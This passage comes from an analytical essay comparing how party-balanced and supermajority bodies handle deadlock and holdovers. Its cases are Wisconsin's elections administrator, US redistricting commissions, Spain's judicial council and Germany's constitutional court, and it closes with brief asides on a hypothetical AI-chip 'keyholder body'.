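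By then many Republicans distrusted Wolfe. Donald Trump had narrowly lost Wisconsin in 2020, and she had become the subject of conspiracy theories about the result. On 27 June 2023 the three Republican commissioners voted to reappoint her and the three Democrats abstained. According to WPR, the state's public radio network, the Democrats wanted to keep her nomination from reaching the Senate, where Republicans could reject it.

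Republican commissioners therefore voted for Wolfe, apparently as a way to remove her. Democratic commissioners seemed to want her to stay, and they kept her in office as a holdover by abstaining. Republican senators voted to fire her anyway that September. They also rejected Joseph Czarnezki, a Democratic commissioner who needed their consent, in what WPR described as retaliation. The commission sued over the vote on Wolfe, and CBS News reported that the senators later called that vote "symbolic" in court filings.

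The Wisconsin Supreme Court settled the matter unanimously in *Wisconsin Elections Commission v. LeMahieu* (2025). By the time the case reached the justices, the legislators had conceded that Wolfe was lawfully in office and that their vote had no effect. They argued only that the commission had a duty to appoint someone once her term ended. Under the statute, the administrator "shall be appointed" for a four-year term, and they read "shall" as a command.

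The justices read the sentence as a description of who appoints the administrator and how. The same statute creates a duty when the post becomes vacant, with a 45-day deadline and a consequence for missing it. They reasoned that the legislature could have written a duty for the end of a term too, but did not. A lawful holdover does not leave a vacancy, so the commission may replace Wolfe but doesn't have to.

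The legislators warned that a partisan minority could keep a holdover in place indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of a bipartisan body. Chief Justice Annette Ziegler, a conservative, replied that replacing or removing Wolfe still takes agreement between the parties, and that without it "the status quo continues". She called this fully compatible with a bipartisan design.

Her answer is right about the voting rule, but the Democratic commissioners had a strong reason to avoid a vacancy, whatever they thought of Wolfe's work. If Wolfe had left and the commissioners had tied over a successor, a Republican-controlled committee of legislative leaders would have chosen an interim administrator to serve for up to a year.

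The ruling relied on a 2022 case that had helped the other party. Frederick Prehn, whom Walker had appointed to the state's natural resources board, refused to leave when his term ended, and the Senate did not confirm the Democratic governor's nominee to replace him. The court's conservative majority held that the end of a term creates no vacancy. Three liberal justices called that result absurd in 2022 but joined the ruling on Wolfe in 2025, explaining that nobody had asked them to overrule the earlier case. Justice Rebecca Grassl Bradley, who had been in the 2022 majority, accused them of preferring one holdover to the other.

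According to WIBA's *Wisconsin Supreme Court rules Elections Administrator can stay on* (2025), Senate Republican leaders complained that "three liberal commissioners" had denied the public a say in who ran elections. Wolfe was still in office for the November 2026 elections, more than three years after her term ended. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, so they could confirm an administrator they like, and Republican commissioners may then have their own reason to abstain.

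### Commissions that draw electoral districts

In most US states, the legislature redraws electoral districts after each ten-yearly census. The majority party can draw them to spread its own voters efficiently and waste the other party's votes, a practice known as partisan gerrymandering. Federal courts have refused to hear complaints about it since 2019. Several states have given the work to a commission instead.

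In *Redistricting Commissions* (2012), the political scientist Bruce Cain sorted these bodies by how independent they are of elected officials and whether they can enact a map themselves. Some only advise the legislature, and others act only if the legislature fails. The most independent kind, in which ordinary citizens draw the maps, usually combines party balance with a voting rule that requires more than a bare majority. Cain argued that this combination could produce deadlock if the parties grew further apart, especially when one side expected a better deal from the courts.

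The maps drawn after the 2020 census tested that prediction.

| State | Seats | Votes needed for a map | Result in the 2020s round | Who drew the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 8 legislators and 8 citizens, split evenly | 6 of the 8 legislators and 6 of the 8 citizens | Deadlock | State supreme court |
| New York | 8 chosen by party leaders, 2 from neither major party | 7 of 10, including one appointee of each leader | Tied five to five | A court's expert for 2022, then the legislature for 2024 |
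| New Jersey (Congress) | 6 Democrats, 6 Republicans, 1 independent | 7 of 13 | Passed seven to six | Commission |
| Arizona | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans, 1 independent | 3 of 5 | Passed three to two | Commission |
| California | 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans, 4 from neither | 9 of 14, including 3 from each group | Passed unanimously | Commission, until voters replaced its map for Congress in 2025 |
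| Michigan | 4 Democrats, 4 Republicans, 5 from neither | 7 of 13, including 2 from each group | Passed eight to five (Congress) | Commission |

### Deadlock in Virginia and New York

Virginia's voters created their redistricting commission in 2020, with about 66% in favour. If the commission failed, the state supreme court would draw the maps. Some Democratic legislators had opposed the plan because Republican-controlled legislatures had chosen most of the justices.

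The commission could not agree on who should draw the first drafts, so it hired one team of mapmakers for each party. In October 2021 three Democratic citizen members walked out of a meeting, which left too few members for a vote, and the commission missed its deadlines. In *Scott v. McDougle* (2026), the Supreme Court of Virginia attributed the failure to "partisan disputes".

The court then appointed two experts, one from each party's list of nominees, and approved their maps unanimously. A Princeton University project that grades maps for fairness gave them an A. Democrats won six of the state's eleven seats in Congress and Republicans five. The court did the job the commission was supposed to do, and Democrats who had distrusted the court had little reason to complain about the result.

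The default was much easier to predict in New York. Its ten-member commission split five to five in January 2022, with one of the two unaffiliated members on each side, and sent the legislature two rival sets of maps. The legislature, where Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, rejected both sets. The commission never submitted a second round, and the legislature passed its own maps, which favoured Democrats.

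Democratic members of the commission therefore had little reason to compromise, although each side blamed the other for the breakdown. Their advantage ended in April 2022, when New York's highest court struck down the maps for Congress and the state Senate by four votes to three. It held that the legislature could not draw its own maps when the commission had not finished the process. An expert appointed by a trial judge drew the maps used that year.

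In December 2023 the same court ordered the commission to try again. This time the commission approved a congressional map by nine votes to one, but the legislature, which had the final say, rejected it and passed a modified version.

Cain had noticed that a fallback affects negotiations before anyone uses it. In Connecticut, where a bipartisan commission takes over if the legislature fails to pass a map, leaders of the majority party can tell members to drop selfish demands or lose control of the process. The threat works because the majority party dislikes the fallback. New York's fallback had the opposite effect because the majority party preferred it to a compromise.

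### A neutral member who breaks the tie

In New Jersey, each party's leaders appoint six members to the congressional redistricting commission, and those twelve choose a thirteenth. If they can't agree, the state supreme court picks between the two leading candidates. In Arizona's smaller version, the four party leaders in the legislature each choose one member from a list that a judicial nominating commission has screened, and those four choose a chair who belongs to neither party.

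A commission with a neutral member can always reach a decision, and it doesn't depend on courts, which Cain thought poorly suited to a political task. Cain's main argument is that each party needs only one more vote and knows the other is seeking the same one, so each has a reason to offer a map that the neutral member could accept. Cain recommended that citizen commissions adopt a version of New Jersey's informal arbitration, in which the neutral member negotiates with both parties, because it lowers the stakes and rewards coalitions.

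New Jersey's record in the 2020s supports both sides. A separate commission of ten party appointees draws the state's legislative districts, and the chief justice adds a neutral member if they deadlock. In February 2022 that commission passed a compromise map nine to two, with support from both parties.

The commission for Congress had a different outcome two months earlier. Its party members could not agree on a thirteenth member, so the state supreme court chose John Wallace, a retired justice of that court whom the Democrats had proposed. Wallace thought that both parties' maps met the legal standards. He chose the Democratic one and explained that Republicans had won the previous round, so it was the Democrats' turn. After Republicans sued, the court asked him for fuller reasons, and he added that the Democratic map was also fairer between the parties. The court dismissed the suit.

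If the tie-breaker may alternate between the parties' maps, the party whose turn it is has no need to moderate its map. The incentive Cain describes depends on the neutral member announcing a standard early and keeping to it.

It is also hard to find a standard for judging whether a map is fair. Edwards and colleagues, in *Can Independent Redistricting Commissions Lead Us Out of the Political Thicket?* (2016), point out that a party with 55% of the vote and 70% of the seats may have benefited from unfair districts or simply won many close races. Some scholars propose that a party with half the votes should win half the seats, but the vote almost never splits exactly in half, so this is hard to check directly. Without an agreed standard, two honest arbitrators could choose different maps from the same pair.

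### All the pressure on one member

Critics argue that tie-breakers move the party conflict without reducing it. When the other four or twelve votes split evenly, the parties have a strong reason to focus on the tie-breaker, first by influencing who gets the seat and later by attacking whoever holds it.

In 2011 the independent chair of Arizona's redistricting commission, Colleen Mathis, sided with the Democrats on important votes, including the choice of a mapping firm. With the state Senate's approval, the Republican governor, Jan Brewer, removed her for "gross misconduct". The state supreme court reinstated her within weeks. The legislature then sued to take back control of congressional maps, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court upheld the commission five to four. Edwards and colleagues write that the majority judged the commission's work favourably, while Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent,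 described it as plagued by partisan intrigue.

Ten years later, the complaints came from Democrats. The new chair, Erika Neuberg, voted with the two Republicans on the congressional and legislative maps. In 2022, Republicans won six of Arizona's nine US House seats, while Democrats won the races for governor and US senator. One election can't prove that the map was biased, for the reason Edwards and colleagues give, but this one was enough to make Democrats doubt the chair's neutrality.

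Cain doubted that better vetting would help. Parties judge a map by its effect on them, so the losing side will distrust the neutral member however carefully that person was vetted. Wisconsin's judges had better credentials for neutrality than almost anyone, and a governing party still abolished their board after one investigation. The choice is between a body that sometimes deadlocks and one that decides but has a member whom one party is likely to resent.

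A single deciding member is also easier to threaten or bribe than a group, which would matter more for a keyholder body than for a commission that draws maps in public and faces lawsuits afterwards.

### Votes from every group

California and Michigan keep neutral members but don't let any one of them decide alone. In California, applicants can't have recently held office or worked for a party. State auditors narrow the applicants to 60, the legislature's four leaders may remove up to 24 of them, and a lottery picks the first eight commissioners, who choose the other six. A map needs at least three votes from Democrats, three from Republicans and three from members who belong to neither party.

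Michigan relies even more on chance. Its secretary of state draws all 13 commissioners at random after legislative leaders strike some names from the pool. A map needs seven votes, including at least two from each party and two from the unaffiliated members.

Both commissions produced maps in 2021. California's voted unanimously. Michigan's congressional map passed with votes from two Democrats and two Republicans, the minimum required from each party, and four of the five unaffiliated members.

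These results count against Cain's fear that balance combined with a high voting threshold would lead to deadlock, but they don't show which feature prevented it. Part of the answer may lie in how many people it takes to block a map:

- In Michigan, three of a party's four members have to refuse.
- In California it takes three of five.
- In Virginia three refusals among the eight legislators were enough, or three among the eight citizens.
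- In New York the two appointees of a single legislative leader could block a map on their own.

The states also chose their members differently. Virginia put legislators on its commission, and New York's leaders chose people they could rely on. Michigan drew voters by lottery from screened volunteers, so its members owed no leader anything and had no seats to protect. The lottery is a much bigger departure from ordinary commissions than a change in the voting rule, and it may have mattered more.

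Michigan also has a fallback that keeps the decision within the commission, whereas California sends a failed map to its supreme court. If no map gets the required votes in Michigan, each commissioner may submit one, and all of them rank the submissions. The highest-scoring map wins, provided that at least two members from outside its author's group ranked it in the top half. If maps tie, the secretary of state picks one at random. Because the same 13 people decide either way, no party can hope to get a friendlier court or legislature by blocking a map.

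Requiring votes from every group doesn't prevent mistakes that every group makes. In December 2023 federal judges found that Michigan's commission had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 legislative districts in and around Detroit, and the commission had to redraw them for later elections.

Cain points out that a fixed party balance often overrepresents one party relative to its normal support, and that a high voting threshold then gives the smaller party an unfair advantage in negotiations. In California, registered Democrats outnumber Republicans by nearly two to one, yet each party has five seats and three Republicans can block a map. People who see district maps as part of the basic rules of elections think both parties, whatever their size, should agree to them, while people who see them as ordinary policy will ask why a quarter of the voters should have a veto.

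### Going around the commission

The commissions in California and Virginia faced their greatest challenge four years after the maps were finished. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Texas, which has no independent commission, redrew the state's districts to gain up to five seats in Congress. This was part of a national effort that President Trump had urged on Republican states. Democrats in states with such commissions argued that they could not keep neutral maps while Republicans redrew theirs.

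California's legislature drew a new congressional map meant to win Democrats up to five more seats and asked voters to approve it as Proposition 50. The measure replaced the commission's map until 2030 and left the commission in charge of the next round of redistricting. Former governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican who had campaigned to create the commission, opposed the measure. Voters passed it in November 2025 with about 64% in favour. Republicans and the US Justice Department challenged the map as a racial gerrymander. A federal panel refused to block it, as did the US Supreme Court in February 2026, so it was in force for the 2026 elections.

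Virginia's Democrats tried something similar and failed. Their amendment would have let the legislature redraw congressional districts in response to other states, and they published a map that would probably have given them ten of the eleven seats. The ballot question was whether to "restore fairness" in the coming elections. Voters approved the amendment on 21 April 2026 by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393, a far narrower margin than the commission had won in 2020.

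Two members of the commission were among the Republicans who had sued to stop it. WYDaily (2026) names one as Virginia Trost Thornton, and the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Scott v. McDougle* (2026) lists state senator Ryan McDougle as the other. They relied on the procedure for amending Virginia's constitution, which requires the legislature to pass an amendment twice, with an election for the House of Delegates between the votes. The first vote took place on 31 October 2025, four days before election day but after early voting had begun.

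The state supreme court ruled four to three for the Republicans on 8 May. The majority held that an election includes the early voting period, so no election had come between the two votes, and that this "incurably taints" the referendum. Chief Justice Cleo Powell wrote in dissent that the majority had contradicted the definition of an election in both Virginia and federal law, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports. The majority also answered the complaint that it should have ruled before people voted, saying that the state's own lawyers had insisted that courts had to wait.

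According to Levitt (2026), the US Supreme Court refused a week later to suspend the ruling in *McDougle v. Nardo*. The 2021 maps stayed in force, and Democrats won eight of the eleven seats in November, two more than before.

Virginia's commission survived because of a mistake in timing, though its supporters can count it as a success. If the legislature had voted six weeks earlier, before early voting began, the new map would probably have been in use. In both states, the commission's survival depended on how hard it was to change the law that had created it, not on the balance of its membership. Wisconsin's judges were protected only by an ordinary statute, which one party repealed in a single session. California required a two-thirds vote of the legislature and a referendum. Virginia required two legislative votes with an election between them, then a referendum.

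Critics of the two measures argue that a commission exists for the moments when a majority badly wants to ignore it. Supporters answer that a rule that binds only one side puts that side at a disadvantage, and that voters are entitled to suspend a rule they made. Both arguments would apply to a keyholder body that limited one country's AI chips while its rivals' chips ran without limits.

Wisconsin's even split now depends on whether a new Democratic majority keeps it. In January 2027 Democrats will control the governorship and both legislative chambers for the first time in 17 years, and they could rewrite the election laws that Republicans passed, including the one that created the Elections Commission. *How Wisconsin Democrats want to transform election law after flipping the legislature* (Shur, 2026) lists the priorities they have announced so far as more money for elections and permission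 for clerks to start processing postal ballots a day early.

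## Spain and Germany: appointments that need rival parties to agree

On Wisconsin's Elections Commission, each party's leaders fill most of their party's seats without the other party's approval. In Spain and Germany, some senior judicial appointments need the approval of three-fifths or two-thirds of a parliamentary chamber. If the parties can't agree on names, the people already in the posts stay on. Spain's parties took more than five and a half years to renew their judicial council, while Germany's took eleven weeks to elect constitutional judges after a first attempt failed.

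### How Spain chooses its judicial council

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints the judges of the Supreme Court and the heads of other courts, disciplines judges, and picks two of the twelve members of the separate Constitutional Court. It does not try cases.

The council has twenty members and a president, who also heads the Supreme Court. Twelve are judges and eight are experienced lawyers. Congress, the lower house, chooses ten members and the Senate chooses the other ten, each by a three-fifths vote. All twenty serve the same five-year term, so parliament replaces the whole council at once.

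The constitution requires a three-fifths majority only for the eight lawyers. At first judges elected the twelve judicial members themselves, but a Socialist majority gave that choice to parliament in 1985. An ordinary statute therefore sets the threshold for those twelve, and a later majority could change it.

### Why renewal failed from 2018

The council that took office in December 2013 was chosen by a parliament in which the conservative People's Party (PP) had a majority in both chambers. Its term ended in December 2018, six months after the Socialist Pedro Sánchez replaced the PP's Mariano Rajoy as prime minister.

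The two parties did reach a deal that November. Nominees of the left would take eleven of the twenty seats, and a conservative judge, Manuel Marchena, would preside. Then the press published a message in which the PP's Senate spokesman told colleagues that the party would control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber "from behind". That chamber tries ministers and members of parliament. Marchena withdrew his name and the deal collapsed.

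The PP gave different reasons for refusing later deals. In October 2022 it suspended talks over Sánchez's plan to change the crime of sedition, which courts had used against Catalan separatist leaders. After the 2023 election it objected to his amnesty for the separatists. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, a PP speaker accused the government of things no Spanish government had done before, including trading "impunity for power", and argued that such a government could not expect the usual agreements. The PP also wanted to return to having judges elect the twelve judicial members. According to The Diplomat in Spain, the government replied that the parties had already negotiated a text and the PP only had to sign it.

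The PP could not always block appointments alone. After the November 2019 election it held only 89 of the 350 seats in Congress. But Vox, a party further to the right, held 52 seats and opposed sharing out the council between parties. Together they had 141 seats, exactly the number needed to block a three-fifths majority. A high threshold gives extra power to any party that refuses all deals, because the other parties have to reach it without that party's votes.

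### Who gained while the old council stayed

The PP had chosen ten of the old council's twenty members, and the president, Carlos Lesmes, had been an official in an earlier PP government. The 2018 deal would have cut the party's share to nine. So each month without a deal kept in place a council more favourable to the PP than any the new parliament was likely to elect.

For more than two years after its term ended, this council kept its full powers and went on appointing senior judges. Supreme Court judges can serve until they are at least 70, so these appointments will outlast several governments. The record of the Congreso de los Diputados shows a left-wing deputy accusing the PP of using the years of blockade to put the most conservative candidates into the high courts. The accusation comes from an opponent, but a party does gain from keeping the old members in place when it expects fewer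 seats on the new body than it has on the old one.

### The 2021 law and the empty courts

The governing parties first tried to bypass the PP. In October 2020 they proposed letting an absolute majority of each chamber choose the twelve judicial members if three-fifths could not agree. European officials criticised the plan, and the parties dropped it.

Instead, in March 2021 they passed a law that reduced the benefit of keeping an expired council in place. Such a council may no longer appoint Supreme Court judges or the presidents of other senior courts, but it keeps its routine work, such as discipline.

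The law removed only one of the PP's two reasons to wait. The old council could no longer add conservative judges, but the left still could not appoint a new council to choose different ones. Judges kept retiring, and by 2024 nearly a third of the Supreme Court's 79 seats were empty. The Ministerio de Justicia renewed the contracts of 35 additional lawyers for a year to help make up for the missing judges. The blockade mostly hurt people waiting for judgments, who had no vote on ending it.

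The law also hurt the government. In 2022 the council and the government were each due to name two judges to the Constitutional Court, and the government could not seat its two without the council's. In July, Parliament restored the council's power to name its two. The council's conservative members then let the September deadline pass, and Lesmes resigned in October in protest at the stalemate.

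In December the governing parties tried to lower the number of votes the council needed for these two appointments. The Constitutional Court voted six to five to stop the Senate from voting on the measure. Two of the six were holdovers whom the measure would have helped to replace. Eight days later the council filled both seats unanimously, and the Constitutional Court soon had a progressive majority.

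### The Brussels agreement of June 2024

In January 2024 the European Commission agreed to host talks between the two parties. It had recommended in 2022 and 2023 that Spain renew the council and then change how it chooses the judicial members. The Commission says its justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, met three times with the minister Félix Bolaños and the PP's negotiator, Esteban González Pons. On 25 June Bolaños and González Pons signed an agreement in Brussels in front of Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission.

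Two other pressures had grown that month. Ara's *The harsh setback for Europe that led to a PP-PSOE agreement* (2025) points to a critical report, adopted by a Council of Europe anti-corruption group four days before the signing, that called the renewal "urgent". Sánchez had also given the PP until the end of June to settle and threatened to change the law on senior judicial appointments if it did not. Outsiders cannot tell which pressure counted most, but Sánchez's threat gave the PP a new reason to settle, because it might have lost influence over the posts it was trying to protect if the law changed.

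Each party chose ten members of the council. Under the agreement signed by PSOE and PP (2024), parliament would vote on the council, a vacant Constitutional Court seat and a bill on judicial independence in the same week of July, ideally on the same day. This schedule reduced the risk that one party would take what it wanted and then abandon the rest of the deal. Both chambers elected the members on 23 July, and the new members took their oaths before the king two days later.

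The agreement also left the choice of a president to the members, "as the law provides". In 2018 the parties had announced a president before there was a council to elect one. The deadlock now moved from parliament to the council, where a president needed twelve of the twenty votes and the members had split into two blocs of ten. They met repeatedly in late July and August without electing anyone. On 3 September, two days before the ceremony with the king that opens the judicial year, they elected Isabel Perelló with 16 votes. She was a Supreme Court judge who had not been among the original candidates.

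### How the new council has voted

The new council started filling posts, and the European Commission (2025) noted in its yearly review that appointments to top courts were under way. The council is no longer evenly split, but it still has no working majority.

On 28 October 2026 the council voted twelve to nine on who would sit on its internal committees. Perelló sided with the ten conservatives and Carlos Hugo Preciado, whom the left-wing party Sumar had nominated and who calls himself an "independent progressive" (Araque Conde, 2026, *Perelló y un vocal de Sumar se vuelven a unir al bloque*). Preciado's list passed, leaving conservatives with a majority on the standing committee, which runs the council between full meetings. The other progressives accused him of handing the council to the right (Pozas, 2026, *El bloque progresista del Poder Judicial carga contra el vocal de Sumar*).

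Twelve of 21 votes are enough to set up committees, but appointing a Supreme Court judge takes thirteen. The winning side was therefore one vote short of filling any of the 15 vacant seats on its own. Herrera (2026), in *El nuevo choque por el control del Poder Judicial congela la renovación*, writes that the committee fight made agreement on those seats less likely.

Each side's newspapers accuse the other of stalling on purpose. *Los vocales 'sanchistas' del CGPJ bloquean los nombramientos en el Tribunal Supremo* (Pérez, 2026) quotes unnamed council sources who say that the nine progressives secretly meant to make no appointments until after the general election of 29 November. The left-leaning *Público* had made a similar accusation in June, when *Bloquear para ganar* (Pascual, 2026) reported that the conservative bloc was refusing to fill a seat in the criminal chamber until three more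 judges there had retired. Neither report proves a motive, but both describe the same tactic, and a bloc that expects a better bargain later has little reason to fill a seat now.

### Waiting for an election

The Senate chooses four members of the Constitutional Court, also by a three-fifths majority, and their terms ended in December 2025. One of those who remain in office is the court's president, Cándido Conde-Pumpido. He was still pressing the Senate to act in October 2026, according to Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *Conde-Pumpido mete presión al Senado para renovar el Constitucional*.

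The old judicial council had favoured the PP while it stayed on, but these holdovers keep a progressive majority on the court. Although the PP therefore had reason to want new judges quickly, Pascual (2026), in *Los planes del PP en el Constitucional para lograr la mayoría*, reported in July that the party planned to wait for the election. It hoped to win three-fifths of the Senate and pick all four judges without the Socialists, which no party had ever done. Monforte Jaén (2026), in *El PP traslada al Constitucional la estrategia del bloqueo*, called this a repeat of the strategy the party had used on the council.

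The PP came first in both chambers on 29 November and won an absolute majority in the Senate. Even with Vox, it is six seats short of three-fifths of the Senate, according to El Plural's *Solo seis asientos en el Senado impiden a PP y Vox controlar* (2026). Regional parliaments appoint some of the senators, so the shortfall can still change.

A party may thus accept a default outcome it dislikes if it expects to have enough seats soon to make appointments without its rivals. A three-fifths threshold forces rivals to negotiate only while each expects to stay below it.

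### How Germany elects its constitutional judges

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has 16 judges in two senates of eight. The Bundestag, the elected lower house, chooses half of each senate, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, chooses the other half. Both chambers elect judges by a two-thirds majority. Judges serve for twelve years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first, and cannot serve a second term.

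In the Bundestag, a twelve-member committee first agrees on a candidate by a two-thirds majority, and then the whole house votes by secret ballot without debate. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the votes of a majority of all members.

The parties make this work through a convention that is not set out in any law. Each party may suggest judges for a certain number of seats, and the others normally accept a qualified candidate. In recent years the formula for each senate has been three seats for the Union (the conservative alliance of CDU and CSU), three for the Social Democrats (SPD), one for the Greens and one for the liberal FDP. When a judge leaves, the party that suggested them usually suggests the successor. A party gains little by blocking another party's candidate, since the seat will stay with that other party and the blocking party will later have its own seats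 to fill.

The February 2025 election weakened the arrangement. The FDP lost all its seats, and the Union, SPD and Greens together had 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the socialist Left Party had 216 between them. The CDU has a standing resolution against working with either party.

### The vote that collapsed in July 2025

On 11 July 2025 the Bundestag was due to elect three judges. The Union had suggested Günter Spinner, a federal labour judge, and the SPD two law professors, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold and Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. The committee had already approved all three with the necessary majority.

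Many Union members refused to vote for Brosius-Gersdorf, mainly because of her writing on abortion. She had argued that there were good reasons to think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity applied only from birth. On the morning of the vote, Union leaders also cited allegations of plagiarism, which she rejected, and asked for a postponement. The parties then took all three elections off the agenda.

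Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August. The SPD replaced her with Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge, and the Bundestag elected all three nominees on 25 September. The counts below are from osna.fm's *German Parliament Elects Three New Constitutional Court Judges*.

| Candidate | Suggested by | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigrid Emmenegger | SPD | 446 | 161 | 6 |
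| Ann-Katrin Kaufhold | SPD | 440 | 166 | 7 |
| Günter Spinner | Union | 424 | 178 | 11 |

With 613 members voting, each candidate needed 409 votes. All three got more than the 413 votes that the Union, SPD and Greens had together, so at least eleven members of other parties voted for Spinner and at least 33 for Emmenegger. The ballot was secret, so nobody can show how many of these votes came from the Left and how many from the AfD.

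The Union's rebels changed who got a seat but not which party chose that person. They also delayed the Union's own candidate by eleven weeks, because the parties had tied the three elections together. The three departing judges stayed on in the meantime. The Union had chosen one and the SPD two, the same split as among their successors, so the delay did not shift the court's balance.

Brosius-Gersdorf suffered most. A year later she warned in an interview that such attacks on the judiciary must not happen again (Walsroder Zeitung's *Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf warnt* (2026)). Qualified people may decline to stand if they expect a public campaign against them, and no formula for sharing seats prevents that.

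### The fallback of December 2024

Seven months before the failed vote, the main parties had changed the constitution to prepare for a longer blockade. They worried that the AfD might one day hold more than a third of the Bundestag and refuse every candidate. The SPD parliamentary group said the aim was to protect the court from enemies of the constitution, and cited events in Eastern Europe.

The Bundestag passed the amendment on 19 December 2024 and the Bundesrat approved it the next day, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024). It put into the constitution several rules that had stood only in ordinary law, including the twelve-year term, the ban on re-election and the rule that judges stay until a successor arrives. It also allowed parliament to create a fallback by statute, which the Bundestag did on the same day. The fallback works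 in four steps:

1. If a chamber has not replaced a judge two months after the term ends, it must ask the Constitutional Court to propose candidates.
2. The court sends a list of names. The chamber may still elect someone who is not on it.
3. If the chamber has elected nobody within three months of receiving the list, the other chamber may fill the seat.
4. The new judge counts as the first chamber's choice, so each chamber keeps its half of the court.

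The second chamber also needs a two-thirds majority to fill a seat. In the Bundestag bill, the sponsors explained that they wanted to fill seats during a blockade while keeping the qualified majority. A fallback to a simple majority would have been quicker, but it would have rewarded a governing majority for letting the first vote fail.

Germany came close to using the fallback in 2025. The seat that went to Spinner had been due for a new judge since late 2024, and the court had proposed him in May 2025. By late August the Bundesrat could have elected someone, but it left the matter to the Bundestag, which was already near a solution.

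The fallback helps most when a party is strong in one chamber and weak in the other. State governments cast the votes in the Bundesrat, so a party that is in no state government has no votes there, however many seats it holds in the Bundestag. The fallback helps much less when the Union, SPD and Greens disagree, because those parties govern in many states and coalitions usually abstain in the Bundesrat when their members are divided. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

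The two-thirds requirement and the fallback are both still in an ordinary statute, so a simple majority could repeal them. In a statement on the reform for the German lawyers' association, Karpenstein recalls that jurists had warned since the 1960s about how much the legislature could do to the court through ordinary law. According to an expert statement by Schneider, the court declined to comment on one disputed part of the reform because the arguments depended on forecasts about future majorities. In October 2026 the government said it saw no need to change the election procedure, which in its view had worked well (Bundestag's *Keine Änderung bei Verfassungsrichterwahl geplant* (2026)).

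### What blocking costs in each country

| | Spain's judicial council | Germany's Constitutional Court |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Three-fifths of each chamber | Two-thirds of one chamber |
| Seats that expire together | All twenty | Usually one to three |
| Expired seats | Members stay, but since 2021 cannot make senior appointments | Judges stay with full powers |
| Effect of blocking on the balance | Kept a majority from an earlier parliament | None, if each party keeps its seats |
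| Cost to the blocking party | Small until 2024 | Its own candidates wait too |
| Fallback | None | The other chamber, after about five months |

Spain and Germany both keep expired members in office, which avoids the empty seats that stopped the US Federal Election Commission. This gave Spain's PP a strong reason to block new appointments, because the division of seats there depends on each new parliament, and a party that has just lost an election is better off if the old members stay. Germany's parties had almost no reason to block, since each expects to keep its seats and would gain none by waiting.

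Replacing all members at once also gives a party more to gain by blocking appointments. A party that blocked appointments to Spain's council kept control of twenty seats with one refusal. Because German terms end at different times, a party would have to keep refusing for years to have the same effect, and each refusal would give the other parties a reason to block its own candidates.

Germany compares well with Spain partly because it hasn't faced a determined blockade. In 2025 the Union wanted a different candidate and had no interest in keeping the seats unfilled. A party with more than a third of the votes and no seats to protect would lose nothing by refusing to agree, and the fallback would then matter a great deal.

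A keyholder body would need a rule for members whose terms have ended. If they could sign as before, a party that liked the old members could block their successors, as in Spain before 2021. If they had to stop signing, blocked appointments could leave too few keyholders to renew the chips' licences. A compromise modelled on Spain's 2021 law would let holdovers renew existing approvals but not grant new ones. That would keep current data centres running, though it would not make the parties agree any sooner.

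### Whether sharing seats removes party influence

Critics say supermajority rules stop one party from taking every seat but encourage two parties to divide the seats between them. In 1986 Spain's Constitutional Court upheld parliament's power to choose the whole council, but warned that the chambers would defeat the constitution's purpose if they shared out the seats according to party strength. The parties did so anyway, and in 2024 two of them divided the seats, ten each. In the Senate debate that followed, Paloma Gómez Enríquez said the method damaged the appearance of judicial independence and public trust in the courts (Senado (2024)).

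The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, largely agreed in October 2025. The Spanish council could not agree on one reform, so it proposed two. Judges would elect the twelve judicial members directly under one proposal, while parliament would keep the final vote under the other, which the Commission regarded as a "political filter", according to The Corner's *Venice Commission Says Spanish System for Electing Judges’ Governing Body*.

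The Commission did not think that election by judges would solve everything, and it warned against politicisation inside the judiciary as well as pressure from outside (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission publishes opinion on election of judicial members*). According to Ara (2025), the worry inside the judiciary is about the judges' associations, which already have a role in choosing candidates. The largest association is conservative, which helps to explain why the PP favours election by judges and the Socialists resist it. In September 2026 the PP brought a bill to Congress to change the system, after the Socialists and their allies had voted down a reform (*El Español*, *El PP lleva al Congreso su 'plan de regeneración' con una ley*, 2026).

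Defenders of shared appointments answer that parties will try to influence any body with this much power, and that rivals who must accept each other's candidates can at least keep out the most partisan ones. Members also don't always do what their party wants. Preciado has voted against the bloc that expected his support, and Perelló, who comes from a progressive judges' association, voted with the conservatives. In November 2023 the German court struck down a central part of the federal government's budget, although the governing parties had suggested several of the judges.

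This defence is stronger for Germany than for Spain. A German judge serves one long term and needs nothing from a party afterwards, and the court publishes the reasons for its decisions. Spain's council mostly makes appointments, including to the chamber that tries politicians, so a party gains more from a loyal member there. The same appointment rule can therefore produce fairly independent members in one body and voting blocs in another.

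Sharing appointments also excludes parties outside the arrangement. The AfD has been the second-largest party in the Bundestag since 2025 but has never had its own nominee on the Constitutional Court. Its co-leader, Alice Weidel, believes that others use the court as a party-political weapon, according to The European Conservative's *Bundestag Ends Deadlock With Election of New Constitutional Court Judges*. Its opponents reply that the supermajority requirement exists partly to keep out a party they regard as a danger to the constitution.

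In the state of Thuringia, the other parties can no longer elect constitutional court judges without the AfD. Election takes two-thirds of the state parliament, and the AfD won 32 of its 88 seats in 2024. ntv's *Bekommt Thüringen bald den ersten AfD-Verfassungsrichter?* (2026) reported in June that the AfD could block everything and that the committees that help to appoint ordinary judges were still incomplete. By October the parties were discussing a package, but it was faltering because the AfD had no candidate to offer (ntv's *Verfassungsrichter gesucht* (2026)). Thuringia's parliament has only one chamber, so no other chamber can elect the judges instead.

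## South Korea and Taiwan: what a low or a high quorum does when parties refuse to fill seats

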